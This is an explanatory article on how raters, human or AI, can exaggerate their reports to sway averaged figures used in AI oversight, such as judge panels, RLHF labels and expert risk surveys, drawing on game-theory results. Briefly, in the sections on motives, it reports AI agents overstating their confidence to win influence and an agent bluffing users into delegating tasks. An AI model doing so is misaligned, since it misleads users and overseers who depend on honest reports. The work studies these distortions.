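# Strategic exaggeration when overseers' reports are averaged

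## What does it mean to average the reports of overseers?

Overseeing artificial intelligence means checking what AI systems produce, how they behave and how much harm they could do. Much of this involves asking several judges for a number and combining their answers into one. The judges may be people who grade a chatbot's replies, specialists who forecast catastrophes, or AI systems that grade another system's work. A rater is any person or AI system whose stated estimate is included, and the aggregate is the combined number.

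An aggregation rule combines the overseers' reports into a single number. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) defines several such rules, including the mean and the median. The mean rule uses the arithmetic average of the reports, sometimes with more weight on some overseers than others. The median rule uses the middle report when the reports are ordered from lowest to highest.

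Suppose five raters judge the risk that an AI system poses, on a scale from 0 to 100. Their private estimates are 5, 10, 20, 35 and 90. If all five report what they think, the reports add up to 160, so the mean is 32. The median is 20. The mean is higher mostly because of the fifth rater, without whom the other four would average 17.5.

### Where oversight relies on averages

The plainest case of averaging overseers' reports is scoring the output of AI systems. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) compared ten AI models on hospital cases, which produced more output than a panel of physicians could score in full. Three AI models, each from a different company, scored all of it independently, and the final score was the mean of their scores. The researchers considered using the median but saw no clear advantage, since the three judges agreed so closely.

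Panels of this kind exist because a single AI judge has biases. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) lists a few, including that a judge may favour its own output, a certain style, or answers in a certain position. In 2024, Verga and colleagues proposed using a panel of smaller models from unrelated families, reasoning that their biases would differ. Some evaluations now use no human raters. In *Beyond Recall* (2026), a study of AI personalization, five AI judges score every response from 1 to 5, and the researchers chose to run more judges and more test conditions rather than pay for human annotation.

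Averaging is harder to see in the training of language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns from their judgments to predict which answers people prefer, and developers then train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook, points out that raters may disagree about which answer is better, so the training has to combine their preferences somehow, even if no one explicitly calculates an average. The chapter also warns that raters may label strategically if they believe certain patterns of labels lead to better outcomes for them.

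Expert forecasts of risk reach policymakers as single percentages. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used a Delphi study, a survey with several rounds in which anonymous experts see a summary of the group's answers and may revise their own. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, with catastrophic meaning, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The study's highest figure, a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities within five years if present practices continue, is the mean of the panelists' estimates. Saeri and colleagues describe such figures as summaries of expert belief, not real-world frequencies.

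They also found that the experts disagreed most about the tails, meaning how much probability to put on catastrophe, and extreme reports move a mean the most. Experts rated only the risk areas they knew, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. If one expert states 60% instead of 10%, whether sincerely or for effect, the mean rises by about 1.5 percentage points with 34 raters and 0.3 with 163.

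*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a variant of Delphi in which the organisers show experts the median of the first-round estimates rather than the mean, so that outliers have less influence on the figure the experts discuss.

### Why the average is popular

An average is easy to compute and to explain to a minister or a customer. *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists this ease of explanation among the reasons why institutions still use the mean for paper reviews, teaching evaluations and engineering risk assessments, although theorists have long known that averaging invites misreporting. Averaging also seems to sacrifice little accuracy. A scheme that gives better forecasters more weight should in principle beat a plain average, but in practice the plain average repeatedly does better, which economists call the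 "forecast combination puzzle". One explanation in *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of this work, is that the weights have to be estimated from limited data, and errors in the weights cancel out the gain.

A second attraction of averaging is that errors cancel. If each rater's estimate equals the truth plus an error, and the errors are independent and centred on zero with the same variance σ², then the average of n estimates has an error variance of σ²/n. The average of 25 such estimates therefore has one-fifth the standard deviation of a single estimate. In a famous example, visitors to a livestock show in the west of England guessed the dressed weight of an ox, and the statistician Francis Galton later analysed their guesses. *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition* (Wallis, 2014) corrects slips in the figures Galton published in 1907, using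 material from the archive. The 787 legible guesses had a median of 1,208 pounds and a mean of 1,197 pounds, which matched the ox's dressed weight.

A perfect hit in a single contest is partly luck, and for errors to cancel, they must fall evenly on both sides of the truth. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020), a sceptical paper, treats the assumption that they do as the first explanation that comes to mind, not as an established fact. Averaging does not remove an error that all raters share. The AI judges in the hospital study were consistently stricter than the human panels used for comparison, so the mean of three such judges is also strict.

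The last reason is fairness. The mean depends on how far a rater's report is from the others, while the median depends only on which side of it the report falls. The mean is the number with the smallest sum of squared distances to the reports, and the median has the smallest sum of plain distances. In the example with five raters, the squared distances add up to 4,730 from the mean of 32 and 5,450 from the median of 20. The plain distances add up to 122 from the mean and 110 from the median. Squaring makes one large disagreement count for more than several small ones, so a rater who sees grave danger where colleagues see little has more influence on the mean. Li and colleagues note that some policymakers want this, even if it allows some cheating.

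Galton objected to the average because it "gives a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness," a line Karl Pearson (1924) quotes in *Statistical Investigations*. According to *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, one of the cases that troubled him was a jury that assesses damages. The jury differs from the contest to guess the ox's weight in a way that matters for AI oversight, because a juror may care a great deal about the size of the award, whereas nobody at the show stood to gain from a heavy or a light average.

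### Belief, report and target

Each rater has a belief, a report and a target. The belief is the rater's private estimate. The report is the estimate the rater states, and it is the only one of the three that others can see. The target is the value the rater wants the aggregate to have.

A rater's target for the panel's figure may match the rater's belief or differ from it. The fourth rater in the example believes that the risk is 35 and, being sure of it, may want the panel's figure to be 35 too. A rater who works for the system's developer could also believe that the risk is 35 but hope for a figure of 10, because a low figure would clear the product for release.

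The fourth rater has a target of 35. If everyone is honest, the average is 32, which she finds too low. The other four reports add up to 125, so she reports 50 to bring the total to 175 and the average to 35. This is exaggeration, because to move the aggregate she states a value further from the others' reports than her belief is.

In game theory, a rater's best response is the report that serves them best, given what the others report. With her target at 35 and the others honest, the fourth rater's best response is 50. A Nash equilibrium is a set of reports in which each one is a best response to the rest, so no rater would want to change their own. If all five raters want the average to match their own belief, the honest reports in the example are not an equilibrium, because at least one rater would rather change their report.

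An aggregation rule is strategyproof if no rater can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. A single counterexample shows that a rule is not strategyproof, and the fourth rater's 50 is one for the mean. The crudest strategyproof rule is a dictatorship, in which one rater, chosen in advance, decides the aggregate. The dictator has no reason to lie, and the other raters cannot affect the result. But the rule ignores four of the five opinions, which defeats the purpose of asking a panel.

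Dietrich and List call a rule manipulable if a rater who disagrees with the aggregate can shift it toward their sincere judgment by misreporting. The mean is manipulable in this sense, but they write that whether people actually misreport depends on how much they know about the others' judgments and on whether they care about being truthful as well as about the outcome. The fourth rater needed to know that the other reports totaled 125, and with a worse guess she might have overshot.

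An outsider who sees only a report of 50 cannot tell why the rater gave it. She may believe 35 and report 50 to pull the average toward her target. She may believe 50 on evidence that supports only 35, which makes her overconfident but not strategic. Or she may expect the others to report too low, and overstate to bring the average closer to the truth. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also separates beliefs from reports in its model of groups of AI agents. Each agent has a private belief and submits a separate confidence report, which can be inflated even when the belief is well calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the agent is right.

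### Four things a rater may want

What a rater does depends on their motive as well as the averaging rule. Four motives cover most of the cases researchers have studied.

Some raters want the aggregate to equal a particular value. Li and colleagues model this with a loss equal to the squared distance between the aggregate and the rater's target. The report affects this loss only through the aggregate, so there is no separate penalty for lying. Economists who study forecasting describe a related type, the partisan forecaster, whose payoff depends on the decisions others make based on the forecast.

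Other raters want the aggregate to be accurate, whatever its value. This is easy to confuse with wanting it to equal one's own belief, but the two goals differ when raters can learn from each other. Suppose a rater believes the right value is 35 and a colleague reports 90. A rater who wants accuracy will treat the 90 as possible evidence and may be glad to see the average move away from 35, while one with a fixed target of 35 will try to pull the average back.

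A third kind of rater is indifferent to the aggregate and wants a high score. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, take as their benchmark a forecaster whose reward depends only on the accuracy of her own prediction, and she reports honestly. To get the same result for probabilities, the payment has to have the right shape. A proper scoring rule is a payment, based on the report and the later outcome, that is highest in expectation when the report equals the belief. Zhou and colleagues use a version of the best-known one, the Brier score:

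S(r, y) = 1 − (r − y)²

Here r is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A rater who believes that an AI system has a 35% chance of causing an accident expects a score of 0.7725 from reporting 0.35, and 0.75 from reporting 0.50. Misreporting always lowers the expected score by the squared gap between report and belief, in this case 0.15² = 0.0225. By contrast, in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model of a winner-take-all contest, forecasters move their reports away from the consensus because they would share the prize with fewer rivals if the truth turned out to be far from it.

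The last motive is reputation or influence. Ottaviani and Sørensen show how wanting to seem well informed can distort a forecast. Suppose public information points to a risk of 20, the fourth rater's private evidence alone points to 50, and the two are equally reliable. Her honest estimate is then 35. If she reports 35, an audience that assumes she is honest will infer that her private evidence pointed to 50. But she expects the truth to be nearer 35, so she would seem better informed if her evidence appeared to have pointed there. To give that impression, she reports 27.5, halfway between 20 and 35. Once the audience realizes this, it stops taking forecasts literally, and in the model's equilibrium forecasts become vaguer instead of leaning toward the public view.

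For AI agents, the reward for exaggerating is more often influence. In the systems that Zhou and colleagues study, stated confidence affects which agents' contributions get further attention and computing time, so an agent may gain by overstating its confidence. *The Confidence Game* (2026) models an agent that can earn a fee by bluffing a user into delegating a task, and that weighs this fee against later damage to its reputation.

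Real raters seldom have just one of these motives, and a mixture of motives need not produce honest reports. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen, 2013) models forecasters who care about their reputation, which makes their forecasts too cautious, and who also want to win a contest, which makes their forecasts too bold. In the model, forecasters tell the truth only when the two effects cancel exactly.

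## Why does a rater who wants a particular result exaggerate?

Under the mean rule, each rater controls only a share of the result. A rater who wants to move the average by one point has to move their own report by several points, so they have a reason to exaggerate even when all the other raters are honest.

Take n raters with equal weight. Rater i has the target tᵢ and submits the report xᵢ, and the other raters' reports add up to S. The average is (xᵢ + S)/n. Setting it equal to tᵢ and solving for the report gives

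xᵢ = n × tᵢ − S

For the fourth rater with honest colleagues, this is 5 × 35 − 125 = 50, as before. If the formula gives a number from 0 to 100, reporting that number is the best response because it puts the average exactly on the target. If the result is negative, the best response is 0, because even that report leaves the average above the target and any higher report would raise it further. Likewise, if the result is above 100, the best response is 100. The rater's belief does not appear in the formula and matters only if it affects the target.

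The formula also gives the size of the exaggeration. If the fourth rater reported honestly, the average would be 32, three points below her target, so she overstates by five times that gap, or 15 points. When raters have unequal weights, the multiplier is 1/w, where w is the rater's share of the total weight. If a panel gives a senior specialist half the weight and four colleagues an eighth each, the specialist has to exaggerate by two points to move the average by one, and each colleague by eight. As Li and colleagues put it, the less influence a player has, the more the player will exaggerate. In the Delphi study of AI risks, an expert on the smallest panel, which had 34 raters, would have had to shift a report by 34 points to move the mean by one. On the largest panel, which had 163, the required shift would have been 163 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale.

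### From honest reports to an equilibrium

The fourth rater's 50 is a best response only as long as the other raters report honestly. Suppose the five raters believe 5, 10, 20, 35 and 90, and each wants the average to match her own belief. They take turns revising their reports after seeing the others' latest reports.

| Who revises | Target | Result of the formula | New report | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
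| Nobody yet | – | – | – | 32 |
| First rater | 5 | −130 | 0 | 31 |
| Second rater | 10 | −95 | 0 | 29 |
| Third rater | 20 | −25 | 0 | 25 |
| Fourth rater | 35 | 85 | 85 | 35 |
| Fifth rater | 90 | 365 | 100 | 37 |
| Fourth rater again | 35 | 75 | 75 | 35 |

After that, no rater wants to change her report. The reports are 0, 0, 0, 75 and 100, and their average is 35. The first three raters would like a lower average, but they are already at the bottom of the scale. The fifth would like a higher one but is already at the top. The fourth has the average she wants. These reports are therefore a Nash equilibrium. The raters reached it without knowing each other's targets, because each needed to see only the others' latest reports.

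The average has risen only from 32 to 35, but the individual reports have become almost useless as evidence of what the raters think. The raters whose beliefs are 5 and 20 both report 0. A reader would see three raters who deny any risk and two who are alarmed, when four of the five hold beliefs between 5 and 35.

Renault and Trannoy (2011) point out in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation* that in an equilibrium of this game, no group of raters can collude to change their reports in a way that benefits every member.

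Sometimes nobody gets their target. *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule* (Renault and Trannoy, 2003) gives an example with four voters of equal weight whose targets, on a 100-point scale, are 20, 40, 60 and 80. In equilibrium two of them vote 0 and two vote 100, so the average is 50. The voter who wants 60 would like a higher average but is already voting 100.

### Why at most one rater stays off the ends

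Both examples follow a general pattern. Li and colleagues proved in 2026 that if all the targets are different, every equilibrium has at most one rater strictly inside the scale. All the others sit at an end. If there is a rater in the interior, the aggregate equals that rater's target. (The theorem concerns pure equilibria, in which raters do not randomize.)

Suppose two raters both report numbers strictly between 0 and 100, and neither wants to change their report. Each could move the average slightly up or down, and would do so if it missed their target. The average must therefore equal both targets, which is impossible if the targets differ.

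This shows what an equilibrium looks like but not that one exists. For that, Li and colleagues use a potential function, a single quantity that changes by exactly as much as a rater's own loss whenever that rater alone changes a report. With equal weights it is

φ = (average)² − (2/n) × (t₁x₁ + … + tₙxₙ)

When the first rater in the table above moves from 5 to 0, her squared distance from the average falls by 53, from 729 to 676, and φ also falls by 53. Every self-interested revision lowers φ in this way, and the equilibria are exactly the sets of reports that minimize φ. Such a minimum always exists on a bounded scale.

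Renault and Trannoy proved the main result for a single scale in their 2003 draft, which a journal published in 2005. They showed that everyone whose target lies above the final average votes for the top of the scale, that everyone whose target lies below it votes for the bottom, and that there is only one possible final average. Their proof requires only that a voter's satisfaction falls as the outcome moves away from the target in either direction, so the loss need not be squared. They also found that the final average equals a generalized median, which in the example is the median of the five targets and the fixed values 20, 40, 60 and 80.

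Li and colleagues extend the analysis to raters who score an AI system on several criteria. If each criterion has its own scale and its own average, the game splits into a separate game for each criterion. A rater can then give the highest or lowest possible score on safety and a score between the extremes on usefulness.

Some real-world evidence of extreme votes comes from a French training tax. Firms choose which schools or programmes receive the tax they pay, so each firm in effect votes on how to divide the total, with a weight equal to its share of the tax. Renault and Trannoy report that firms, particularly small ones, typically give everything to one institution. That fits the prediction, but a firm would do the same if it had a single favourite school or wanted to save paperwork.

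### When raters do not know each other's targets

On many panels, raters report once and at the same time, without knowing what their colleagues want. Li and colleagues model this by assuming that each rater knows only her own target and the probability distribution of the others' targets. Her best response has the same form as before, except that she subtracts the total she expects the others to report instead of the actual total.

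Suppose that all targets between 0 and 100 are equally likely and all reports have equal weight. The problem is symmetric around the middle of the scale, so a rater expects each colleague to report 50 on average. With five raters, she expects the other four reports to total 200, so her best response for a target of t is 5t − 200. She therefore reports 0 if her target is below 40 and 100 if it is above 60. Only the 20% of possible targets between those cut-offs lead to an intermediate report. With ten raters, her best response is 10t − 450, the cut-offs are 45 and 55, and 90% of possible targets lead to an extreme report. With n raters, that share is 1 − 1/n.

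Raters who don't know what their colleagues will do are no more moderate, but they can exaggerate in the wrong direction. The fourth rater, who wants an average of 35, reports 75 when she knows what her colleagues will report. If she knows only that their targets are uniformly distributed, she expects their reports to total 200. That is already more than the 175 that would give the average she wants, so she reports 0. The first three raters also report 0, and the fifth reports 100. The average is 20, which is 12 points below the honest average and 15 below what she wanted. She was unlucky, because only about 9% of panels have at least four of their five targets below 40 when targets are uniform.

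In a large group, such surprises average out. *The Bayesian Average Voting Game with a Large Population* (Renault and Trannoy, 2005) allows other distributions of targets and a broader class of preferences. As the largest individual weight shrinks towards zero, so does the range of targets that lead to an intermediate report. A voter with a lot of weight may want to fine-tune the outcome, but one with very little weight will almost always give the highest or lowest report allowed.

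They also show that the average approaches the same value whether or not voters know each other's targets. With equal weights, that value equals the share of voters who want a higher one. If 30% of a large panel wants a figure above 30, those 30% report 100, the rest report 0, and the average is 30. Hiding raters' targets from each other therefore does little to prevent exaggeration on a large panel.

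### The tug-of-war over shared information

Raters who are biased but still care about the facts want a result that changes with the facts, not a fixed target. *Rational exaggeration and counter-exaggeration in information aggregation games* (Rausser, Simon and Zhao, 2015) studies panels of such raters. In one example, a corporate board is deciding how much to invest in a project. Each member investigates one aspect, such as cost or risk, and learns its true score. Everyone agrees that the investment should depend on the average of the true scores, but some members want a figure somewhat above that average and others want one below it. The members know each other's biases but not each other's findings.

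In equilibrium, a member adds the same amount to her finding whatever the finding is, until the scale cuts her off. The amount has two parts:

shift = n × bias + the total by which she expects the others to understate

Rausser and colleagues call the first part exaggeration and the second counter-exaggeration. Suppose two board members rate on a scale with no ends, and the first wants the result five points above the truth while the second wants it five points below. If the second member is honest, the first adds 10 points. The second then subtracts 20, 10 to achieve her own aim and 10 to cancel her colleague's shift. The first then adds 30, the second subtracts 40, and so on. The escalation never ends, because the first member needs the two shifts to add up to 10 and the second needs them to add up to −10.

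Rausser and colleagues prove that no pure equilibrium exists if all raters can report any number they like. Only the ends of the scale stop raters from exaggerating ever further. In equilibrium, all but at most one rater must have some chance of reporting the highest or lowest number allowed.

A limit on one side of the scale is enough to stop the escalation, but it favours whoever wants to move the average away from that limit. If the scale in the running example had a floor of 0 and no ceiling, the fifth rater would report 450, everyone else would report 0, and the average would be 90, the fifth rater's target. Rausser and colleagues find the same tendency in their model, where the member with the strongest upward bias gets her preferred result on average. Estimates of monetary damages have such a scale because they cannot fall below zero and have no natural maximum. A jury that averaged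 its members' figures would therefore give the most power to the juror who wants the largest award.

The escalation stops when exaggerated reports reach the ends of the scale, where they lose information. A colleague who knows a rater's bias can subtract the shift from a report inside the scale and recover the finding, but a report of 100 reveals only that the finding was above some threshold. Suppose that five raters' findings are uniformly distributed from 0 to 100, that each upward bias has a matching downward bias, and that the strongest bias is four points. The model implies that the rater with the strongest upward bias adds about 63 points, so she reports 100 for any finding above 37. On a panel of 13, a rater with the same four-point bias would report 100 whatever she found.

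Changing the width of the scale does not solve the problem of exaggeration. Rausser and colleagues show that, in symmetric panels, widening a scale that already covers every possible finding does not affect the raters' welfare, because they shift their reports further by exactly the extra room. A scale too narrow to express some findings makes everyone worse off.

More raters can make the problem worse, because a rater who wants to move the average by a fixed amount must shift their own report further when the group is larger. An earlier working paper, *Rational Exaggeration in Information Aggregation Games* (Rausser, Simon and Zhao, 2008), shows that as the group grows, first the raters with extreme biases and then the moderates end up reporting 0 or 100 regardless of what they know, and the average converges to a constant that does not depend on anyone's private information. The average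 of a very large panel of strategic raters therefore reveals only how many are biased in each direction, whereas a larger panel of honest raters gives a better average because their errors cancel.

The 2015 article finds, seemingly to the contrary, that adding a strategic rater always improves the decision if the new rater investigates an aspect that nobody else covers. This result assumes that biases are small enough, relative to the size of the panel, for every rater's report to still depend at least partly on the evidence. Under that assumption, a distorted report about a neglected aspect is better than no report.

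### How far can the average stray?

In the running example the strategic average is only three points from the honest one. Renault and Trannoy derive limits on how large the difference can become when raters have fixed targets. Let μ be the honest average and y the strategic one, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Then

1 − √(1 − μ) ≤ y ≤ √μ

They derive the limits for large groups, but a simple argument works for a panel of any size. In equilibrium, raters with targets below the average report, y, report 0, so only raters with targets of at least y contribute to the average. None of them can report more than 1, so they must make up at least a share y of the panel. The honest average is therefore at least y × y, which gives the upper limit on y. The same argument with the scale reversed gives the lower limit.

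If the honest average is 50 on a 100-point scale, the strategic average must lie between about 29 and 71. That distortion is moderate, given that nearly everyone is reporting an extreme. For comparison, the median of an honest panel with an average of 50 could be anywhere from 0 to 100.

The results are less reassuring near the ends of the scale, and estimates of catastrophic risk are often near the bottom. An honest average of 1% can turn into anything from 0.5% to 10%. Suppose 90 of 100 experts want a figure of 0 and the other 10 want 10%. Their honest reports average 1%. If they all report strategically, the 10 report 100% and the 90 can go no lower than 0, so the average rises to 10%. The median of an honest panel with an average of 1% could not exceed 2%.

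Exaggeration is asymmetric because raters with low targets have more room to overstate than to understate. Someone who wants 2% can understate by at most two points, while someone who wants 10% can overstate by up to 90. Renault and Trannoy show that exaggeration raises the average when targets become steadily rarer towards the top of the scale.

### Do the assumptions hold?

The prediction of extreme reports depends first on raters wanting different averages. If they all want the same figure, any set of reports that averages to it is an equilibrium, including the honest one. Other raters want the average to be as low as possible, as an employee of the company under review might. Li and colleagues show that such a rater can do no better than to give the lowest possible report, whatever the others do.

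Raters also need to know how the organisers will combine the reports. Li and colleagues leave the case of unknown weights to future work, but the example suggests that not knowing them would affect some raters more than others. In equilibrium, the other raters' reports alone bring the average to 35, while the third rater wants 20. She should report 0 whether her weight is a fifth or a fiftieth. The fourth rater needs to know her weight because she must work out how many points will raise the average from 20 to 35.

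The most doubtful assumption is that lying costs nothing. Suppose that a rater whose target equals her belief also dislikes misstating it, and that a misstatement of five points bothers her as much as an average that is one point off target. Her loss is then (average − t)² + 0.04 × (x − t)², and minimizing it gives

exaggeration = gap × w / (w² + 0.04)

where w is her weight and the gap is the distance between her target and the average that would result if she were honest. The table shows how many points she exaggerates for each point of the gap, ignoring the ends of the scale.

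| Raters on the panel | Lying is free | Lying has a cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 34 | 34 | 0.7 |
| 163 | 163 | 0.2 |

Even a mild dislike of lying reverses the effect of panel size. On a large panel, a lie achieves so little that it is hardly worth telling. The theory's most extreme prediction, that large panels lose all their private information, therefore holds only for raters who don't mind lying. The penalty of 0.04 used to represent this dislike is arbitrary, but any fixed penalty of this form has the same effect once the panel is large enough.

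Many real raters seem reluctant to exaggerate. Rausser and colleagues grant that many, perhaps most, people who write online reviews or evaluate teachers do not act strategically. In a laboratory test that Renault and Trannoy cite, the average fell between the honest and the strategic predictions. But a few strategic raters can produce the strategic result. If the first three raters in the example are honest and the other two are strategic, the reports are 5, 10, 20, 40 and 100, and the average is still 35.

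Finally, the models describe a single decision. Raters who meet again may worry that colleagues or organisers will remember an inflated report, which would give them another reason not to lie. But repetition does not guarantee honesty. LIBOR was a benchmark interest rate calculated as a trimmed mean of banks' estimates of their own borrowing costs. Banks submitted these estimates every working day, and many had a financial interest in the result. Rausser and colleagues cite LIBOR as a case of manipulation that led to criminal and civil charges and huge settlements.

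## What should a rater report who wants only an accurate average?

So far, raters have exaggerated because they wanted different results. But raters who all want the average to be as close to the truth as possible also have a reason to exaggerate, because averaging the most accurate beliefs does not usually produce the most accurate average.

Suppose five raters have read the same public report on an AI system, and each has also run a private test. The public report and the tests are all equally reliable, so each rater sensibly gives half the weight to the public report and half to her own test. In the average of their beliefs, the public report has half the weight and each test has a tenth. Someone who had seen all six pieces of evidence would give each a sixth. The public report has three times the weight it should have, because every rater's belief includes it.

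With 100 raters, the public report still has half the weight in the average, although it is only one of 101 pieces of evidence. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, calls this shared information bias and notes that it does not shrink as the crowd grows.

Satopää's *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* focuses more on the other side of the problem, that evidence known to only one rater gets too little weight. In his example, one doctor sees a patient's scan and another sees a blood test, and each concludes that the patient is 90% likely to be healthy. Someone who had seen both results would be more confident than either doctor, but the mean and median of the two reports are both 90%. Satopää proves that if raters use their evidence correctly, a rule that always gives a result strictly between the lowest and highest of differing reports cannot, in practice, use all the information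 in them.

### How much should she exaggerate?

In a model with normal distributions, five raters agree before any tests that the unknown quantity has mean 0 and precision 1 (precision is one divided by the variance). Each rater then sees a private signal s, which is the truth plus an independent error with precision 1. The signal is as reliable as the prior, so each rater's belief is s/2, and the average belief is half the average signal. The best estimate from all the evidence is the sum of the five signals divided by six, or 5/6 of the average signal.

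Suppose one rater wants the most accurate average and knows that the other four will report their beliefs. She sees a signal s and expects the truth to be s/2. She expects each colleague to see a signal of s/2 and report s/4, so she expects their four reports to total s. For the average to be s/2, the five reports must total 2.5s, so she reports 1.5s, which is three times her belief.

If her colleagues reason the same way, 1.5s is too high. When every rater reports a times her own signal, a rater with signal s expects her four colleagues' reports to total 4 × a × s/2 = 2as. Adding her own report gives 3as, which must equal 2.5s, so a = 5/6. Each rater therefore reports 5/6 of her own signal, and the average is exactly the best estimate.

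In an earlier example, public information pointed to a risk of 20, the fourth rater's private evidence pointed to 50, and she believed the risk was 35. On a panel of five, she would report 65 if she alone were strategic and 45 if all five raters were.

| What the five raters report | Expected squared error of the average |
|---|---|
| Everyone reports her belief, s/2 | 0.30 |
| One reports 1.5s, the others s/2 | 0.22 |
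| Everyone reports 5s/6 | 0.17 |
| Everyone reports 1.5s | 0.70 |

For comparison, a single rater's belief has an expected squared error of 0.50.

With n raters, each rater's equilibrium report is n/(n + 1) times her signal. Her report therefore never exceeds her signal, which is twice her belief, however many raters there are. When raters instead have conflicting fixed targets, only the ends of the scale limit their reports.

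### Why a common goal leads to a good equilibrium

The economist Andrew McLennan showed in 1998 that whenever everyone has the same goal, the strategies that give the group its best possible expected result are a Nash equilibrium. If one member could do better by changing only her own strategy, everyone would do better, so the original strategies would not have been the best possible.

The best report for a rater who wants only an accurate average may not be an honest one. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996) found something similar for voting in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*. The Condorcet jury theorem holds that a majority is more likely than any single member to pick the better of two options. Most proofs had assumed that people vote for whichever option they privately think is better. In Austen-Smith and Banks's model, such votes are not a Nash equilibrium,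 even though all the voters want the same thing.

This can happen under a unanimity rule. Suppose five reviewers can release an AI system only if all of them vote for it. Before testing, the system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Releasing an unsafe system is as bad as blocking a safe one, and each reviewer has a private test that is right 70% of the time. A reviewer whose test went badly thinks the system is only 30% likely to be safe. But her vote matters only if the other four vote for release. If they vote honestly, their four tests went well and only hers went badly, so the system is 93% likely to be safe and she should vote for release.

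In both examples, honest reports fail because the rule combines them poorly. If the overseer of the five raters announced that she would multiply the average by 5/3, reporting honest beliefs would produce the best estimate and, by McLennan's argument, would be an equilibrium. But the raters have to know about the correction. If they report 5s/6 and the overseer also multiplies by 5/3, the expected squared error rises to 0.54, which is worse than using one rater's belief alone.

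The equilibrium also demands a lot of knowledge from the raters. Peker (2022), in *Incentives for self-extremized expert judgments to alleviate the shared-information problem*, derives it for panels on which only some raters have private evidence. Suppose K of N raters have a private signal worth ℓ observations each, and the shared information is worth m observations. In equilibrium, each of the K raters multiplies her signal by

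Nℓ / (m + Kℓ)

This is 5/6 in the example above. If only one of the five raters had a private signal, it would be 2.5. A rater therefore has to know how many of the other raters have private signals and how reliable those signals are.

She also has to know how they will report it. If two of the five raters each report 1.5s because they believe nobody else is strategic, the expected squared error is 0.22, the same as with one such rater. With three, it rises to 0.30, the same as when everyone reports honestly, and with four it rises to 0.46.

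Averaging can still work well when raters' goals only partly agree. *Continuous decisions by a committee* (Rosar, 2015) studies strategic committee members whose preferred decisions depend on each other's private information. When that information is uniformly distributed, using the average report serves the group better than using the median, provided the organisers choose the range of allowed reports optimally.

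### Do people exaggerate for the sake of accuracy?

Peker tested this in an online experiment with 321 students in the United States, who predicted how many heads would come up in 100 flips of a biased coin. Each participant saw ten sample flips shared by everyone and ten of her own. Some earned a bonus for the accuracy of their own prediction, and others for the accuracy of a group's average. The groups had 4, 9 or 29 simulated members, who predicted what the shared sample suggested.

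If the common sample had six heads and the private sample seven, a participant's best estimate was 65. With four simulated colleagues reporting 60, she had to report 85 to bring the average to 65. In the larger groups, the ideal report was often outside the scale, so her best option was to report 0 or 100.

Compared with participants rewarded for their own accuracy, the others shifted their predictions toward their private evidence, as they should have, by an average of 4.5 points in groups of 5, 6.5 in groups of 10 and 3.8 in groups of 30. But most who exaggerated did so less than was ideal, and few did it consistently. One member's shift of 4.5 points in a group of 5 moves the average by only 0.9 points, and a shift of 3.8 points in a group of 30 moves it by about 0.1.

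A second experiment, with 295 participants, replaced the simulated colleagues with people. The average shift was 3.4 points in groups of 10, and more participants shifted in the wrong direction than in the first experiment. Peker concludes that rewarding group accuracy could reduce the bias but might not remove it. Each group had only one member with private evidence, so the experiments did not test whether several such raters can coordinate. Coordinating is probably harder, and many participants struggled even when they knew exactly what their colleagues would report.

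### Correcting the average afterwards

An overseer can instead ask for honest beliefs and correct the average herself. The simplest correction, called extremizing, is to move the average further from the prior, as multiplying by 5/3 does in the Gaussian example. The right factor depends on how much the raters' evidence overlaps. If all five had seen the same signal, their average belief would already be the best estimate, and extremizing would make it worse.

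The overseer also has to know the prior. For yes-or-no events, forecasters often extremize the combined probability, moving it further from 50%, but Peker and Wilkening (2025), in *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs*, warn that this can make forecasts worse when the raters share a biased prior. Satopää's example of the two doctors shows why the prior matters. Suppose the scan and the blood test err independently. If the patient was 50% likely to be healthy before the tests, two reports of 90% imply a probability of almost 99%. If the patient was 95% likely to be healthy, each test lowered the probability to 90%, and together they imply 81%.

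Forecasts of catastrophe are especially sensitive to the choice of prior. For example, the Delphi study of AI risks reports a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm. Forecasters often extremize on the log-odds scale, which replaces the probability p with the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Increasing the forecast's distance from the prior by half on that scale lowers it to about 13% if the prior is 50%, but raises it to about 38% if the prior is 5%.

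Palley and Soll proposed a way to learn about the overlap from the raters themselves, in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (2019). Each rater gives her own estimate and also predicts the average of the others' estimates. The fourth rater, with public information at 20 and a belief of 35, would predict an average of 27.5, because she expects her colleagues' private evidence to point to 35 and expects them to settle halfway between that and 20. A rater with no private evidence would give the same number twice. The gap between the two answers shows which way the private evidence points, and the method, called pivoting, moves the average further in that direction:

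result = f + ψ × (f − g)

Here f is the average estimate, g is the average prediction of the others' estimates, and ψ sets the size of the correction. In a large crowd, the ideal ψ is 1/(p × w), where p is the share of raters with private evidence and w is the weight they give it in their beliefs. The overseer usually doesn't know p or w. Palley and Soll's "minimal pivot" sets ψ to 1, the smallest value the formula allows. Rilling's "neutral pivot" sets it to 2. He proves that in large crowds this is the largest correction whose expected squared error never exceeds that of the plain mean, whatever p and w are.

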